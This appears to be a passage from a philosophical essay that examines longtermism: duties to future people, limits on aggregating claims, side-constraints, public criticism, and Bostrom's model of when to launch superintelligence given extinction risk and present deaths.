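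Greaves and MacAskill think premise 2 is clearest when a donor has already decided how much to give and is only choosing a cause. Giving to AI safety instead of malaria prevention breaks no promise and costs the donor nothing extra. A career in safety research may require some sacrifice, but usually not an extreme one. The premise is less certain when the question is how much to give in total, or how much a whole society should spend on the far future. They answer that even if there is a limit to the sacrifice morality can require, society is far below it, and so are most people in rich countries. *The moral case for long-term thinking* (MacAskill, Greaves and Thornley 2021) concludes more bluntly that "we are morally required to take up these efforts".

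The duty is narrower than many critics assume. In *How to neglect the long term*, Wilkinson points out that even this version of longtermism requires people to do what is best for the far future only when a decision meets the conditions in premise 1.

The argument depends heavily on what "stakes" means. In a war, the danger is plain and a nation's effort has a fair chance of averting it. On Greaves and MacAskill's figures, a $4,000 donation has only about a 1 in 25 billion chance of averting a catastrophe, so its stakes are high only in expectation. Someone could accept premise 1 for wartime emergencies and reject it when the chance of success is tiny. The dispute over fanaticism therefore applies to this argument too, at least for individual donors.

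### Does anyone have a duty to do the most good?

Charlotte Unruh, a philosopher who argues against a duty to make the future go best, rejects premise 1. She thinks the duty to help others is itself limited. People should help "often enough", but they may choose whom to help and how, and they do not need a special excuse each time they pass over the best option. On this view, a person who gives generously to a local hospice has done her duty, even if the same money could have done far more good elsewhere.

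Richard Yetter Chappell replied in *In defense of stakes sensitivity* with a case in which a person is drowning and your finger rests on a button that would send a robot lifeguard. It would be indecent to lift your finger without pressing the button, and a personal commitment to music would not excuse you. Chappell then adds a second button that would support the arts, and only whichever button you press first will work. Some people may think you are free to choose the arts over one life, but hardly anyone would think so if the lifeguard button instead prevented a genocide. Chappell concludes that the freedom to favour our own causes shrinks as the stakes rise.

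This is a strong objection to unlimited latitude. But the button is certain to work, while a donation to AI safety almost certainly changes nothing, so we can't infer from this case how quickly latitude shrinks when success is unlikely. Chappell also argues that the word "duty" matters less than philosophers suppose, since good people want to act well and not merely to avoid wrongdoing. Unruh could agree that it would be better to give to the more effective cause, but the two would still disagree about whether a donor who gives elsewhere does anything wrong, which is the question the stakes-sensitivity argument was meant to settle.

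Another objection comes from the non-identity problem. In *Staking Our Future*, Mogensen challenges the step from what is best to what we ought to do. According to the Global Priorities Institute's summary, he reasons that making future lives much better usually benefits no particular person, because the people with the better lives would otherwise never have existed. He compares this with an imaginary woman, Hiroko, choosing whether to have a mildly happy child. He argues that increasing wellbeing without benefiting anyone in particular may be the best thing we can do and still not be obligatory.

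Greaves and MacAskill think Mogensen's argument proves too much. Most of the expected damage from climate change will fall on people not yet born, and any climate policy will affect which people are born, but governments clearly ought to act. This reply defeats the view that we have no duties at all when our choices affect who will exist, but Mogensen's position could survive in a narrower form. Future people who face famine might have a complaint about being left without basic necessities, even if they owe their existence to the policy that caused the famine. People with good lives have no such complaint, even if people with extraordinary lives could have existed instead. A duty to prevent misery is therefore easier to defend against Mogensen than a duty to fill the galaxies with extremely happy people.

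### Adding up small claims

The newest academic criticism concerns whether future people have claims on us strong enough to outweigh those of people alive now. Floris (2026) observes that philosophers have mostly discussed longtermism within consequentialism, as an "undirected" duty to do good, meaning one owed to nobody in particular. If duties are instead owed to individuals, we have to ask how much each individual stands to gain.

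Curran (2025), in *Longtermism and aggregation*, explores this question with the case of a runaway train that will kill an unconscious man on the track unless a bystander pulls a lever to stop it. Stopping the train will make its passengers late. The bystander has to pull the lever however many passengers there are, even if their inconvenience adds up to more harm than the man's death. Many people conclude that small claims cannot combine to outweigh a much larger one. They may grant that the total harm to the passengers would be greater and still deny that this total determines what anyone should do.

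The strictest theories of this kind only compare one person's claim with another's. Partly aggregative theories add claims together when each is reasonably close in strength to the claim on the other side. Saving ten people from paralysis may then take priority over saving one from death, but sparing passengers a delay could not, however many passengers there were.

Curran applies these theories to choices between treating someone who is almost sure to die without help and slightly lowering the risk for a large population. The table combines cases from the 2025 paper and from Curran's chapter *Longtermism and the Complaints of Future People* in *Essays on Longtermism*.

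| Population at risk | Reduction in each person's risk of death | Lives saved in expectation | Patients who could be treated instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million people threatened by AI | 1 in 2 million | 50 | 10 |
| 100 million people threatened by a disease | 1 in 20,000 | 5,000 | 1 |
| 10 million people living below a volcano | 1 in 2,000 | 5,000 | 1 |

In every row, protecting the population saves more lives in expectation, but each patient has a far stronger claim than any member of the population. If we compare people's prospects beforehand, the patients' claims take priority.

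A different approach is to consider the people who will actually die. If the disease strikes people independently, about 5,000 of the 100 million will almost certainly die without the treatment. We don't know who they are, but each has as strong a claim as the patient, so this approach favours treating the population. The argument fails when everyone shares the same risk. If the disease would kill either all 100 million people or nobody, there is only a 1 in 20,000 chance that anyone will die, and Curran discounts each person's complaint accordingly. Asteroids, supervolcanoes and uncontrolled AI are shared risks. She concludes that people sceptical of aggregation should deny that we must fund such long-term work, and that in many cases they should even consider it impermissible.

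The volcano is the obvious difficulty for Curran, because a government surely ought to protect a city of ten million, even if that means failing to save one patient elsewhere. She answers that we should judge whole programmes of protection instead of single projects. Suppose a country had 2,000 such cities, each with its own volcano. The chance that at least one volcano would erupt is about 63%, so a government that protected every city could reasonably expect to save a great many people. Protecting only one city would give it just a slight chance of saving anyone.

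Humanity can go extinct only once, so nobody can spread the risk over thousands of similar cases. But a single programme could have a good chance of success if the danger were large and the work effective. Halving a 10% risk from AI would raise every living person's chance of escaping the catastrophe by five percentage points, and a person's claim to that protection is not obviously trivial. Curran's objection is therefore strongest against work that only the size of the distant future can justify.

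Her conclusion also depends on what else the money could buy. Suppose a bed net costs $5 and it costs $4,000 in nets to save a life. One life is then saved for every 800 nets, so each net lowers its owner's risk of death by about 1 in 800. If the risk of death from AI is 10% and $1 billion would remove a hundredth of that risk, the AI work lowers everyone's risk by 1 in 1,000. Before anyone knows who will die, each person's claim to a net is therefore almost equal to each person's claim to the AI work. If claims depend instead on who will actually die, nets have the advantage, because malaria mostly strikes people separately and $1 billion of nets is nearly certain to save some 250,000 of them. An identified patient whose life an operation would save has a stronger claim than either group.

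Greaves and MacAskill had already replied to critics of aggregation. A Briton who enlisted in the Second World War, like a person who votes or joins an important protest, hardly changed any other individual's prospects. Some of these people still have a duty to act, and the natural explanation is that many tiny benefits add up. Greaves and MacAskill concede in a footnote that none of their examples involves giving up a chance to save many identified people. This is a large concession, because Curran's cases involve exactly that sacrifice.

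A commenter on Chappell's post attributed to Mogensen the related idea that benefits may add up fully when we judge how good an outcome is, but not when we judge how strong our reasons are. Chappell found it incoherent to think that you ought to do something while hoping that you won't. The same puzzle arises for the bystander at the lever, though most people are much more confident about that case than about the theory. Karri Heikkinen, who traces the conflict to the premise about stakes, advises longtermists to argue directly against the theories that limit aggregation, because he thinks trying to accommodate them does not work.

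### Special duties to people alive now

People usually think they owe more to their friends, relatives and benefactors than to strangers. In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener asks whether such ties could justify caring less about the distant future. He gives the example of the United States choosing between helping Ukraine resist the Russian invasion and investing in AI safety. According to the strong view he criticises, the effects on the 43 million Ukrainians themselves would be practically irrelevant.

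Discounting the future by even 0.01% a year would reverse this, but Riedener finds it hard to believe that time matters in itself. If the universe were going to freeze at midnight for a thousand years without anyone noticing, you would have no less reason to buy your partner a present for their birthday tomorrow.

He thinks kinship, friendship, gratitude and compensation justify some extra concern for the present, but not enough to block the argument. They give us reason to favour some people over strangers, but we owe a good deal even to strangers. If an action could affect a quadrillion unrelated people living today, hardly anything would seem more urgent, and future people have at least as strong a claim on us as those strangers would.

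Riedener therefore looks for reasons to care less about future people than about present strangers, and one of them is authenticity. He describes Leah, a Zen teacher who realises that meditation bores her and that she doesn't believe what she teaches. Her life is inauthentic because she serves values she doesn't appreciate. He expects people in a million years to have friendships, art and virtues utterly unlike ours, so someone who devoted her life to those goods would be inauthentic in the same way. He also argues that our influence on such distant goods is too indirect to give our lives much meaning. He accepts that we should probably do much more for the far future than we do now, but thinks we should often help our contemporaries even when long-term work would do more good.

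Riedener's reasons apply better to some futures than to others. We may be unable to appreciate the music of beings who can sense magnetic fields, but we can understand that torture would be terrible for them. Even if he is right, preventing a miserable future could be as authentic as preventing misery today.

A duty to repair harm limits what a person is free to give away. Someone who owes $10,000 to a neighbour whose house she damaged may not donate the money to another cause, even if it would do more good there. The duty is therefore more than a reason to give the neighbour's interests extra weight, which is how Riedener treats compensation and which large enough numbers can outweigh. Thorstad cites Chiara Cordelli for the view that such reparative duties come before discretionary giving. If rich countries owe compensation for past injustices, some of the money in Greaves and MacAskill's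 "altruistic budget" may not be those countries' to allocate. Greaves and MacAskill can accept this objection within their own argument, because an unpaid debt could count as a side-constraint, and they can still say what people should do with the remaining money.

Thorstad warns that most of these objections have "a difficult task" if they accept the longtermists' numbers. Using one of the estimates for asteroid detection, he asks whether it is really obvious that we should not save future lives at fourteen cents each. The warning applies to anyone who only gives the present more weight. It applies less to Curran, who holds that the number of small claims makes no difference, or to Cordelli, if debts come before donations no matter how much good the donations could do. Their objections don't depend on how many lives are at stake, but as a result they have implausible implications in other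 cases, such as the single city below a volcano.

### The limits that longtermists set

The leading longtermists say they reject active harm. In his 2013 paper, Bostrom wrote that reducing existential risk should dominate whenever people act out of "an impersonal concern for humankind as a whole". Ord tells readers of *The Precipice* "Don't act without integrity", and warns that one person acting without it could discredit the whole cause. In *What We Owe the Future*, MacAskill writes that simple calculations in favour of doing harm for a good end are "in practice, almost never correct". He also thinks doing harm is plausibly wrong even when it would bring about the best outcome.

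In a footnote on atrocities, Greaves and MacAskill ask whether the guillotine would be justified if the French Revolution led to a freer and more democratic world, and they give two reasons why not. First, serious side-constraints may be absolute or nearly so. Second, there is almost always another way to achieve a similar amount of long-term good. France, for example, could have become a liberal democracy without the Terror.

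Whether longtermism supports these limits depends on the moral theory it is combined with. For someone who thinks that killing innocent people is always wrong, the size of the future makes no difference. Many philosophers are more moderate and think that high enough stakes can override even serious constraints. Suppose a moderate would permit killing an innocent person if it saved at least a million lives in expectation. With 10²⁴ future lives at stake, lowering existential risk by one part in 10¹⁸ would meet that condition. A constraint that sounds almost absolute in ordinary life would then offer very little protection. To keep it, a moderate would have to require a substantial chance of success, refuse to add up the claims of future people, or reject a fixed threshold.

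A strict utilitarian cannot appeal to side-constraints and can object to wrongdoing only because of its bad effects. This objection is stronger than it may seem, because those effects can be astronomical too. Suppose an assassination has a one in a million chance of preventing an existential catastrophe and a two in a million chance of causing one, by starting a conflict or discrediting safety work. The assassination is then a terrible choice whether the future holds 10¹⁶ lives or 10⁵⁸. A larger future makes both effects more important, so it cannot turn a harmful plan into a beneficial one.

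Ord's warning about discrediting the cause is an argument of this kind. It works as long as people judge correctly that violence and fraud do more harm than good. Someone confident enough that they do more good than harm could wrongly conclude from the same theory that they are justified, which is a good practical reason to treat the prohibitions as fixed.

Bostrom qualifies Maxipok by specifying when it applies, but this leaves open what to do when impersonal concern conflicts with a promise or with someone's rights.

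### Public criticism since 2021

Émile Torres, a philosopher and former longtermist, brought these worries to a wide audience in 2021 with essays in *Current Affairs* and *Aeon*. Singer discussed them that October in his column "The Hinge of History", which Common Dreams (2021) republished. He credited Torres with the point that longtermism can make present problems short of extinction look tiny and offer "a rationale for doing almost anything" to improve our chances of spreading beyond Earth.

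Singer was responding to a blog post in which Karnofsky suggested that people alive now might help determine whether billions of stars become inhabited. Singer granted that this could be true, but he recalled that Lenin and Stalin had used Marx's vision of communism to justify their crimes, and that the Nazis had appealed to a "Thousand-Year Reich". He wasn't accusing any present-day advocate of wanting atrocities, but he noted that Marx had not foreseen the terror of a regime that ruled in his name.

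The comparison is a fair warning about how people can misuse a doctrine, but it is not evidence that the doctrine is false, and on its own it is little evidence about how likely the misuse is. The review *Radical longtermism and the seduction of endless growth* similarly argues that the radical version could be extremely dangerous if people in power took it literally, and treats MacAskill's moderate version as a separate target.

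Singer advised reducing the risk of extinction by means that also help people now and in the near future. He thought enabling people to escape poverty and get an education was as likely to improve the long-term future as almost anything else. If so, most of the conflict would disappear, but he gave no evidence for this claim. Greaves and MacAskill's estimates imply that AI safety work does more good, although they left out any long-term effects of bed nets. Singer's advice is also hard to reconcile with his 1972 principle. If people must prevent great harms whenever they can do so with little sacrifice, and future people count equally, they cannot choose poverty relief merely because it is the safer option. They need some reason to think it does comparable good.

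Alice Crary (2023) went further than Singer, calling longtermism a "toxic ideology" and tracing its faults to consequentialism, the view that right actions are those that produce the most value. Greaves and MacAskill designed the stakes-sensitivity argument for people who reject consequentialism, so this criticism alone does not refute it. But the criticism does apply to their measure of what is at stake, which requires comparing the value of outcomes.

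#### Lives in rich and poor countries

Critics have often quoted a passage from Beckstead's doctoral thesis, *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013). Beckstead argued that, "from a global perspective", what matters most is the general course of our descendants' development over the coming millions, billions and trillions of years. In the disputed passage, he applied this idea to saving lives. He thought that saving a life in a rich country might have larger ripple effects, because rich countries innovate more and their workers are more productive. It now seemed more plausible to him that saving a life in a rich country matters substantially more than saving one in a poor country, "other things being equal".

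Beckstead compared the indirect effects of saving people, and contrasted his conclusion with the ordinary humanitarian view that saving lives in rich and poor countries is about equally important. He did not claim that poor people's lives were worth less to them or that their suffering mattered less. Other things are also far from equal. If it costs $4,000 to save a life in a poor country and $1 million in a rich one, donors should switch to the rich country only if the ripple effects make saving a life there at least 250 times as important.

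His reasoning is weak even on longtermist premises. Innovation and productivity mainly speed up development, which on Bostrom's argument matters far less than safety and could add to the risk. A longtermist would need evidence about how each life affects risk or humanity's trajectory, and national income is a poor guide to either.

The passage still supports one serious complaint, that a person who ranked everyone by their effects on the far future could leave somebody to die because another person was more useful. The side-constraints in the stakes-sensitivity argument would not prevent this, because choosing whom to rescue does not usually violate anyone's rights. Greaves and MacAskill have a much weaker answer to people who would neglect the poor for the sake of the future than to people who would kill for it.

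#### Who should decide

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who had worked on existential risk at Oxford and Cambridge, made a political objection in *Democratising Risk* (2021). They argued that the field had developed around a "techno-utopian approach", which combined total utilitarianism, strong longtermism and the hope of transforming humanity through technology. Few people hold this combination of views, and Cremer and Kemp thought it wrong for a small, unrepresentative group to define which losses count as existential and which risks are worth running to avoid them. They also feared that governments would use talk of catastrophe to claim emergency powers. They wanted more democratic deliberation and for researchers to study extinction separately from the question of which futures are desirable.

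The danger they describe is plausible. Following maxipok would mean choosing the authoritarian world government in MacAskill and Assadi's example, even though it does more harm than good. A longtermist can reply that future people have no vote, so a democracy may neglect them. That is a reason to give their interests some representation, but it doesn't give researchers or donors the authority to act on everyone's behalf.

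Philosophers have done little work on the problem. Barrett and Schmidt, in *Longtermist political philosophy*, note that almost no political philosophy engages with longtermism. They also note that longtermists usually argue from beneficence, while political philosophers are more concerned with values such as justice and legitimacy. Even if longtermists correctly calculated the best policy, that would not settle who may impose it on people who disagree.

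### What people's conduct can show

Critics sometimes point to the conduct of rich admirers. In 2022, Elon Musk reposted a link to Bostrom's 2003 paper with a comment calling it likely the most important paper ever written. The repost is evidence that he approved of the paper, but hardly evidence that it guided his decisions. He founded his rocket company, SpaceX, in 2002, before the paper appeared. His interest in settling space quickly also fits the paper's opening calculation better than its conclusion that safety should come first.

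The case of Sam Bankman-Fried is more troubling. He founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was a major donor to longtermist causes until FTX collapsed in November 2022. Earlier that year, the economist Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried was willing to play, and to keep playing, provided the extra value was truly additional. Each round raises the expected value by 2%. After ten rounds, the expected value is about 1.22 times its starting level, but the chance that anything survives is about 0.1%.

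A jury convicted him of fraud in 2023. At the trial, his former colleague Caroline Ellison testified that he had described himself as a utilitarian and did not think rules against lying and stealing fitted within that view. His interview and her testimony suggest that he was willing to be reckless about risk and did not accept firm side-constraints. They do not establish that concern for the far future caused the fraud. People commit fraud for many reasons, and taking customers' deposits violates the kind of constraint that Greaves and MacAskill say applies.

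Ord and MacAskill had both warned against wrongdoing in the name of a good cause, and a prominent supporter of that cause committed an enormous fraud anyway. Their warnings show that they rejected such conduct, but the case makes those warnings less reassuring because written warnings may not be enough to prevent it.

Funding is better evidence about neglect. Vaden Masrani warned in *Against longtermism* (2020) that people could use the reasoning behind strong longtermism to end funding for any charitable cause. Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that effective altruist donors spent about $416 million in 2019, with about 44% going to global health, 13% to farm animal welfare, and roughly 10% each to AI and biosecurity. At that time, these donors were not putting existential risk before everything else.

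The figures predate the growth of concern about AI in the 2020s, so they are a poor guide to how donors divide their money now. They also don't show where the money would have gone without longtermism, which one would need to know to measure how much people alive today have lost because of it. If a donor moves $1 million from bed nets to AI safety, and saving a life with bed nets costs $4,000, about 250 fewer people survive, even if total spending on global health keeps rising. But if the argument attracts a donor who would otherwise have bought a yacht, nobody in a poor country loses anything.

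## Safety or speed for people now alive, 2003 to 2026

Bostrom's 2003 paper ends with advice for person-affecting utilitarians. They don't count the lives that extinction would prevent, so they have no reason to accept a delay of millions of years for a one-percentage-point gain in safety. Bostrom's advice to them depends on whether anyone now alive might live to benefit from settling space.

### The two answers of 2003

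If nobody now alive will benefit, extinction deprives existing people of only the 40 or so years each has left. Existential risk is then very important but not overriding, and what a person-affecting utilitarian should work on depends on which cause she is best placed to help.

The second answer applies if some people might live long enough. Bostrom thought it overconfident to put the chance of this below 1%, since somebody might find a way to halt ageing within decades and technological forecasts are unreliable. If a survivor could live for a billion years, a 1% chance of surviving would give each person an expected ten million years, and the 40 years are negligible in comparison.

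It is less clear that a billion years, or a galaxy's worth of resources, would be so good for one person. Bostrom pointed out that Bill Gates doesn't seem dramatically better off than many people with far less money. But he thought future technology might turn resources into wellbeing in new ways, by enlarging people's minds and prolonging their lives. He also saw no clear reason why extra healthy years must lose their value. This is a gamble on a small chance of an enormous benefit, so anyone who distrusts such gambles when they are made for humanity has the same reason to distrust this one.

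For a person-affecting utilitarian, a delay in curing ageing is also a disaster, because someone who dies of old age a year before the cure gains nothing from humanity's survival. Such a utilitarian therefore has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the risk that people now alive will die before the cure arrives, but "Astronomical Waste" (2003) does not explain how to do this.

### Whether present lives are enough

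Other writers asked whether existential risk might deserve priority for the sake of people already alive, even without any hope of greatly extended lives. In 2022, the journalist Matthew Yglesias argued that people can support longtermist causes without caring more about the distant future. According to a summary of his argument in the newsletter Future Matters, it is enough to persuade them that the risks are significant and threaten the present generation. The newsletter noted that Scott Alexander and the AI safety researcher Neel Nanda had made similar arguments.

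Eli Lifland, a forecaster, replied that putting existential risk first may require caring about future people after all. He had just published a group's forecasts, which put the chance of an existential catastrophe from an AI takeover by 2100 at 25%. Even so, on his rough estimates, work on existential risk was not clearly more cost-effective than standard work on global health. Benjamin Todd added that the best longtermist projects would probably do less good per dollar as the field grew more crowded.

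Greaves and MacAskill's figures for what the work achieves show how much the answer varies by cause. The table counts only the eight billion people now alive.

| Work | Cost of saving one existing life |
|---|---|
| Finding the remaining large asteroids | $45 billion |
| Preparing for pandemics | $70 million |
| AI safety, if the risk is 0.1% | $12,500 |
| Bed nets | $4,000 |
| AI safety, if the risk is 10% | $125 |

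The pandemic figure understates the benefit of that work because it leaves out the smaller outbreaks that the same spending would prevent, which might be most of the benefit for people alive now. AI safety matches bed nets once the risk of everyone dying reaches about 0.3%, assuming that $1 billion still removes a hundredth of the risk. If that assumption is true, Yglesias's argument works well for AI. Someone who puts the risk at 25% and still finds the two causes about equal must expect $1 billion to remove only about one part in 8,000 of it.

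Future Matters also quoted a compromise from Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer. Someone who finds the person-affecting view more plausible could still admit that she might be wrong, and so give possible lives some small value. Because there are so many possible lives, even that small value would often make reducing extinction risk highly cost-effective. If each of Bostrom's 10¹⁶ future lives on Earth counted for a ten-thousandth of a present one, together they would still outweigh everyone now alive by more than a hundred to one.

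### Surgery for a fatal condition

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, returns to the case in which a technology, here superintelligence, might greatly extend the lives of people now alive. Some writers compare building superintelligence to playing Russian roulette with the whole species. Bostrom prefers to compare humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die in surgery but will die of the disease without it. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence that shared our aims might be able to cure ageing.

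His simplest calculation assumes that people now have an average of 40 years left. After a successful launch, everyone would have the yearly risk of death of a healthy person in their early twenties, about 0.07%. At that rate life expectancy is 1/0.0007, or roughly 1,400 years. If x is the probability that the launch immediately kills everyone, launching now gives people longer lives on average than never launching if

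1,400(1 − x) > 40

This means that 1 − x must be greater than about 0.03, so x must be less than about 97%. The general condition is

x < 1 − q₀m₁/(q₁m₀)

where m₀ is the yearly risk of death without superintelligence, m₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch, and q₀ and q₁ are the quality of a year of life before and after. It comes from comparing q₀/m₀, the quality-adjusted years people can expect without a launch, with (1 − x)q₁/m₁. If life afterwards is twice as good, the limit rises to 98.6%. If superintelligence adds only 20 years to people's lives and doesn't improve them, the limit is 33%.

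The limit also falls if people care less about later years. At a discount rate of 3% a year, the 1,400-year life is worth about 33 years and the 40-year life about 18, so x must be below 44%. Bostrom told a reader on LessWrong that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be highly misleading, because the simple model ignores many important factors, including the chance to wait.

### How long to wait

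If safety research makes a launch less dangerous over time, the best choice may be to launch later. Bostrom assumes that the risk starts at p₀ and falls at a steady rate r, so that after t years it is p₀e^(−rt). People can then expect to live for

E(t) = (1 − e^(−m₀t))/m₀ + e^(−m₀t)(1 − p₀e^(−rt))/m₁

more years. The first term is the time they live before the launch. The second multiplies their chance of living to see it by the chance that it goes well and by the 1,400 years that follow. E(t) is greatest at

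t* = (1/r) ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or at zero if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. Roughly speaking, waiting another year is worthwhile as long as the fall in risk protects more people than will die of other causes that year.

If the risk is 20% and safety research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best delay is eight months, after which the risk is still about 19%. The table gives some of the delays in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. Each column after the third adds one assumption to those of the column before.

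| Initial risk | Share of risk removed per year | No discounting | Discounting at 3% | Life twice as good after launch | Diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 50% | 7 months | 8 months | no delay | 4 months |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | no delay | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 1% | no delay | 29 years | no delay | 4.4 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
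| 95% | 1% | 31 years | 93 years | 44 years | 46 years |

(The paper prints 14.3 years for the undiscounted delay in the last row, but a LessWrong reader noticed that its own formula gives 31.4.)

Discounting favours waiting because it makes the distant reward less valuable. If life after the launch is better, people lose more with each year of delay, which favours launching sooner. The last column assumes that ten extra years mean more to someone who would otherwise have 30 left than to someone who would have 1,390. Few people would bet their lives on a coin toss to double the years they have left, and someone with this attitude will usually wait longer for a safer launch.

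Bostrom concludes that long delays make sense only if the initial risk is very high and safety research makes slow but useful progress, since fast progress soon finishes the work and negligible progress makes waiting almost useless. The results are less stable than this suggests, however. In the third row, the best delay goes from zero to 29 years and back to zero as the assumptions change. The best launch date can also be very dangerous. In the fourth row, people who wait the recommended 8.4 years still face a 21% chance that everyone dies.

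The model also assumes too many deaths during a short wait. A constant risk of 1 in 40 means that 2.5% of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day is about 62 million a year, or 0.8% of the world's population. Most people alive are fairly young and will die decades from now. If m₀ is 0.8%, the best delay in the second row, without discounting, is about eleven years instead of eight months. The death rate among people now alive will rise as they age, which would shorten the best delay a little, but it would still be much closer to a decade than to a few months.

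The best launch date also differs between people. Those who are old, ill or poor have less to lose and less time to wait, so Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst off favours an earlier launch. A later launch is favoured if 70 years is a full life and further years add little, because then the young have the most to lose. Bostrom rejects that view, arguing that old age seems unattractive mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might cure.

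### A short pause near the end

Bostrom expects safety research to progress fastest just after somebody has built an AGI, when researchers can study the real system and use it to help them. In his main scenarios, they reduce the risk at an annual rate of 70% for the first 0.3 years, 25% for the next year, 5% or 10% for the next five years, and 2% after that. The first 1.3 years would roughly halve the risk.

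This leads to his advice to develop AGI quickly, then pause briefly before full deployment, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The best pause is often 3.6 months or 1.3 years. He assumes that research slows down at these same points, so the numbers mostly reflect his choice of those points. The general idea that a pause of a given length achieves more once the system exists is more convincing.

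The advice to hurry before AGI is built is harder to defend, even for people now alive. Suppose AGI is five years away, the risk is 50%, and research reduces it by 5% a year until then. If developers could build AGI immediately, the best choice under the model would be to do so and then pause for 1.3 years before launch. This would raise the risk at launch from about 20% to 26%, which means about 470 million more deaths in expectation. That is more than the 310 million ordinary deaths that occur in five years, at 62 million a year. Hurrying still comes out ahead in the model because it assumes far more early deaths than actually occur and discounts later years.

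Bostrom also considers the case where people learn about the danger by testing the system. They should then launch soon if the system keeps passing and wait if it keeps failing. This policy is valuable only if those in charge are willing to act on a failed test.

He warns that badly run pauses could do more harm than good:

- A pause that comes too early may seem pointless and make people less willing to stop later.
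- Development may move to secret or military projects, or to less cooperative countries.
- If chips and algorithms keep improving during a pause, progress may be explosive when it ends.
- The machinery needed to enforce a global ban could become totalitarian, or the ban could become permanent.

He looks most favourably on a pause in which a leading developer uses up its lead over its rivals, because this needs no new authority and ends when a rival catches up. But he estimates that any such lead is only a few months. That might be enough for the shorter of his two typical pauses, but the longer one, of 1.3 years, would require rivals or governments to cooperate. The longer pause would therefore carry many of the dangers he lists.

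### What the paper sets aside

In the paper, Bostrom considers only existing people and only what he calls "mundane" matters, leaving out aliens, simulations, infinite value and the moral status of digital minds. He also postpones the question of what is best for all future generations, and wrote on LessWrong that he might never return to it. He does not claim that the paper supports any particular policy.

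In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström called the restriction to existing people "a kind of deniability clause". Häggström, who credits Bostrom as a major influence on his views of AI, feared that people would read Bostrom's paper as a case for racing ahead, while Bostrom could answer critics by saying he had only worked out what one moral view implies. Häggström held Bostrom responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first.

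Bostrom replied to similar complaints in the LessWrong discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. He said that he wouldn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered, but that it might be one part of a more plausible view, or have some votes in a "moral parliament" that represents several theories. He thought it worth studying the parts one at a time. This is a reasonable method, but the paper's conclusion departs from it by stating without qualification that surgery is the appropriate analogy. A patient's death in surgery doesn't prevent all future generations from being born, as human extinction would.

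Existing people also care about more than the length and quality of their own lives. The AI researcher Jan Kulveit mentioned that people want their children to be happy, the world not to end, and to live in a world they understand. Bostrom replied that concern for children favours waiting but concern for elderly parents favours hurrying, so these may roughly cancel out. He left the wish for the world not to end to the analysis he had postponed. That is a large omission even from a study of existing people, because many of them would see the end of humanity as a loss to everything they have worked for.

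Häggström also objected that the paper leaves out consent. He thinks anyone who wants to build superintelligence should at least have the agreement of a solid majority of the world's people. When Kulveit complained that the surgery analogy left out the patient's wishes, Bostrom answered that an analysis can inform a choice no matter who makes it, and that the actual process would probably not be the most legitimate one anyway. This reply explains why he studied the trade-off separately, but it doesn't justify imposing superintelligence on eight billion people who have not agreed to it.

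Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, rejected the person-affecting view itself as a basis for public decisions. He pointed out that under this view, earlier generations should have gambled everything on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on people who might exist in future millennia. Habryka agreed that people care less about future generations, but said this is very different from being indifferent to extinction.

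Other readers thought the model left out important possibilities. One feared that a few powerful people would control the AI and keep everyone else in permanent servitude. If that were as bad as a successful launch would be good, each percentage point of probability of servitude would cancel one percentage point of probability of success. Another suggested cryonics, the freezing of people after death in the hope of reviving them later. If it worked, people who died before the launch could still benefit from it. Bostrom agreed that progress in cryonics or anti-ageing medicine would justify a longer wait, though he doubted that many people would choose to be frozen.

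### When future people count a little, or fully

One reader of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* calculated what would happen if people gave up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of future generations. If the initial risk is 20% and falls by a tenth each year, people maximize their own life expectancy, at 1,120 years, by delaying the launch eight months. If they accepted 1,008 years instead, they could wait eleven years, which would cut the risk at launch from about 19% to 6%. In every case in Bostrom's undiscounted table, the same sacrifice would delay the launch by at least four years.

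On the 2003 argument, a total utilitarian should wait even longer, until another year of research would reduce the risk by less than one in a billion. With the same 20% risk and the same progress, this would take about 160 years, or about 50 if other dangers threatened extinction at a rate of 1% per century in the meantime. The delays of eight months, 50 years and 160 years all rest on the same technical assumptions about AI.

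The same disagreement arises over technology other than AI. *The Returns to Science In the Presence of Technological Risks* (Clancy 2024), first released in 2023, examines whether a philanthropist should try to speed up science as a whole. It compares the gains in income and health with the danger that advances in biology will let terrorists design deadly viruses. Clancy estimates that a dollar spent on science does about 70 times as much good as a dollar given to someone who earns $50,000 a year. If engineered viruses could never end civilisation, the benefits would outweigh the harm as long as the viruses raised the yearly death rate by less than about 0.15 percentage points. The forecasts Clancy uses are well below that threshold.

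Those forecasts come from a tournament in which 170 people debated existential risks. Half were specialists and half were superforecasters, people with a good record on short-term predictions. Clancy calculates that the specialists' forecasts imply a yearly risk of extinction 140 times as high as the superforecasters' forecasts do. Clancy leans towards the superforecasters, and on their figures only someone who values the long-run future extremely highly should oppose faster science. On the specialists' figures, one version of the model implies that someone should oppose it if they value the future at more than 100 years of the world's present welfare.

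People now alive have about 40 years left on average, so without a breakthrough in life extension their future is worth roughly 40 years of present welfare. That is below the specialists' threshold, so someone who counts only existing people could welcome faster science even on the more frightening forecast. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives on Earth are worth about 125 million years of present welfare, over a million times the threshold. If the specialists are right, even someone who counted those lives at a millionth of their full value would have reason to slow science down.
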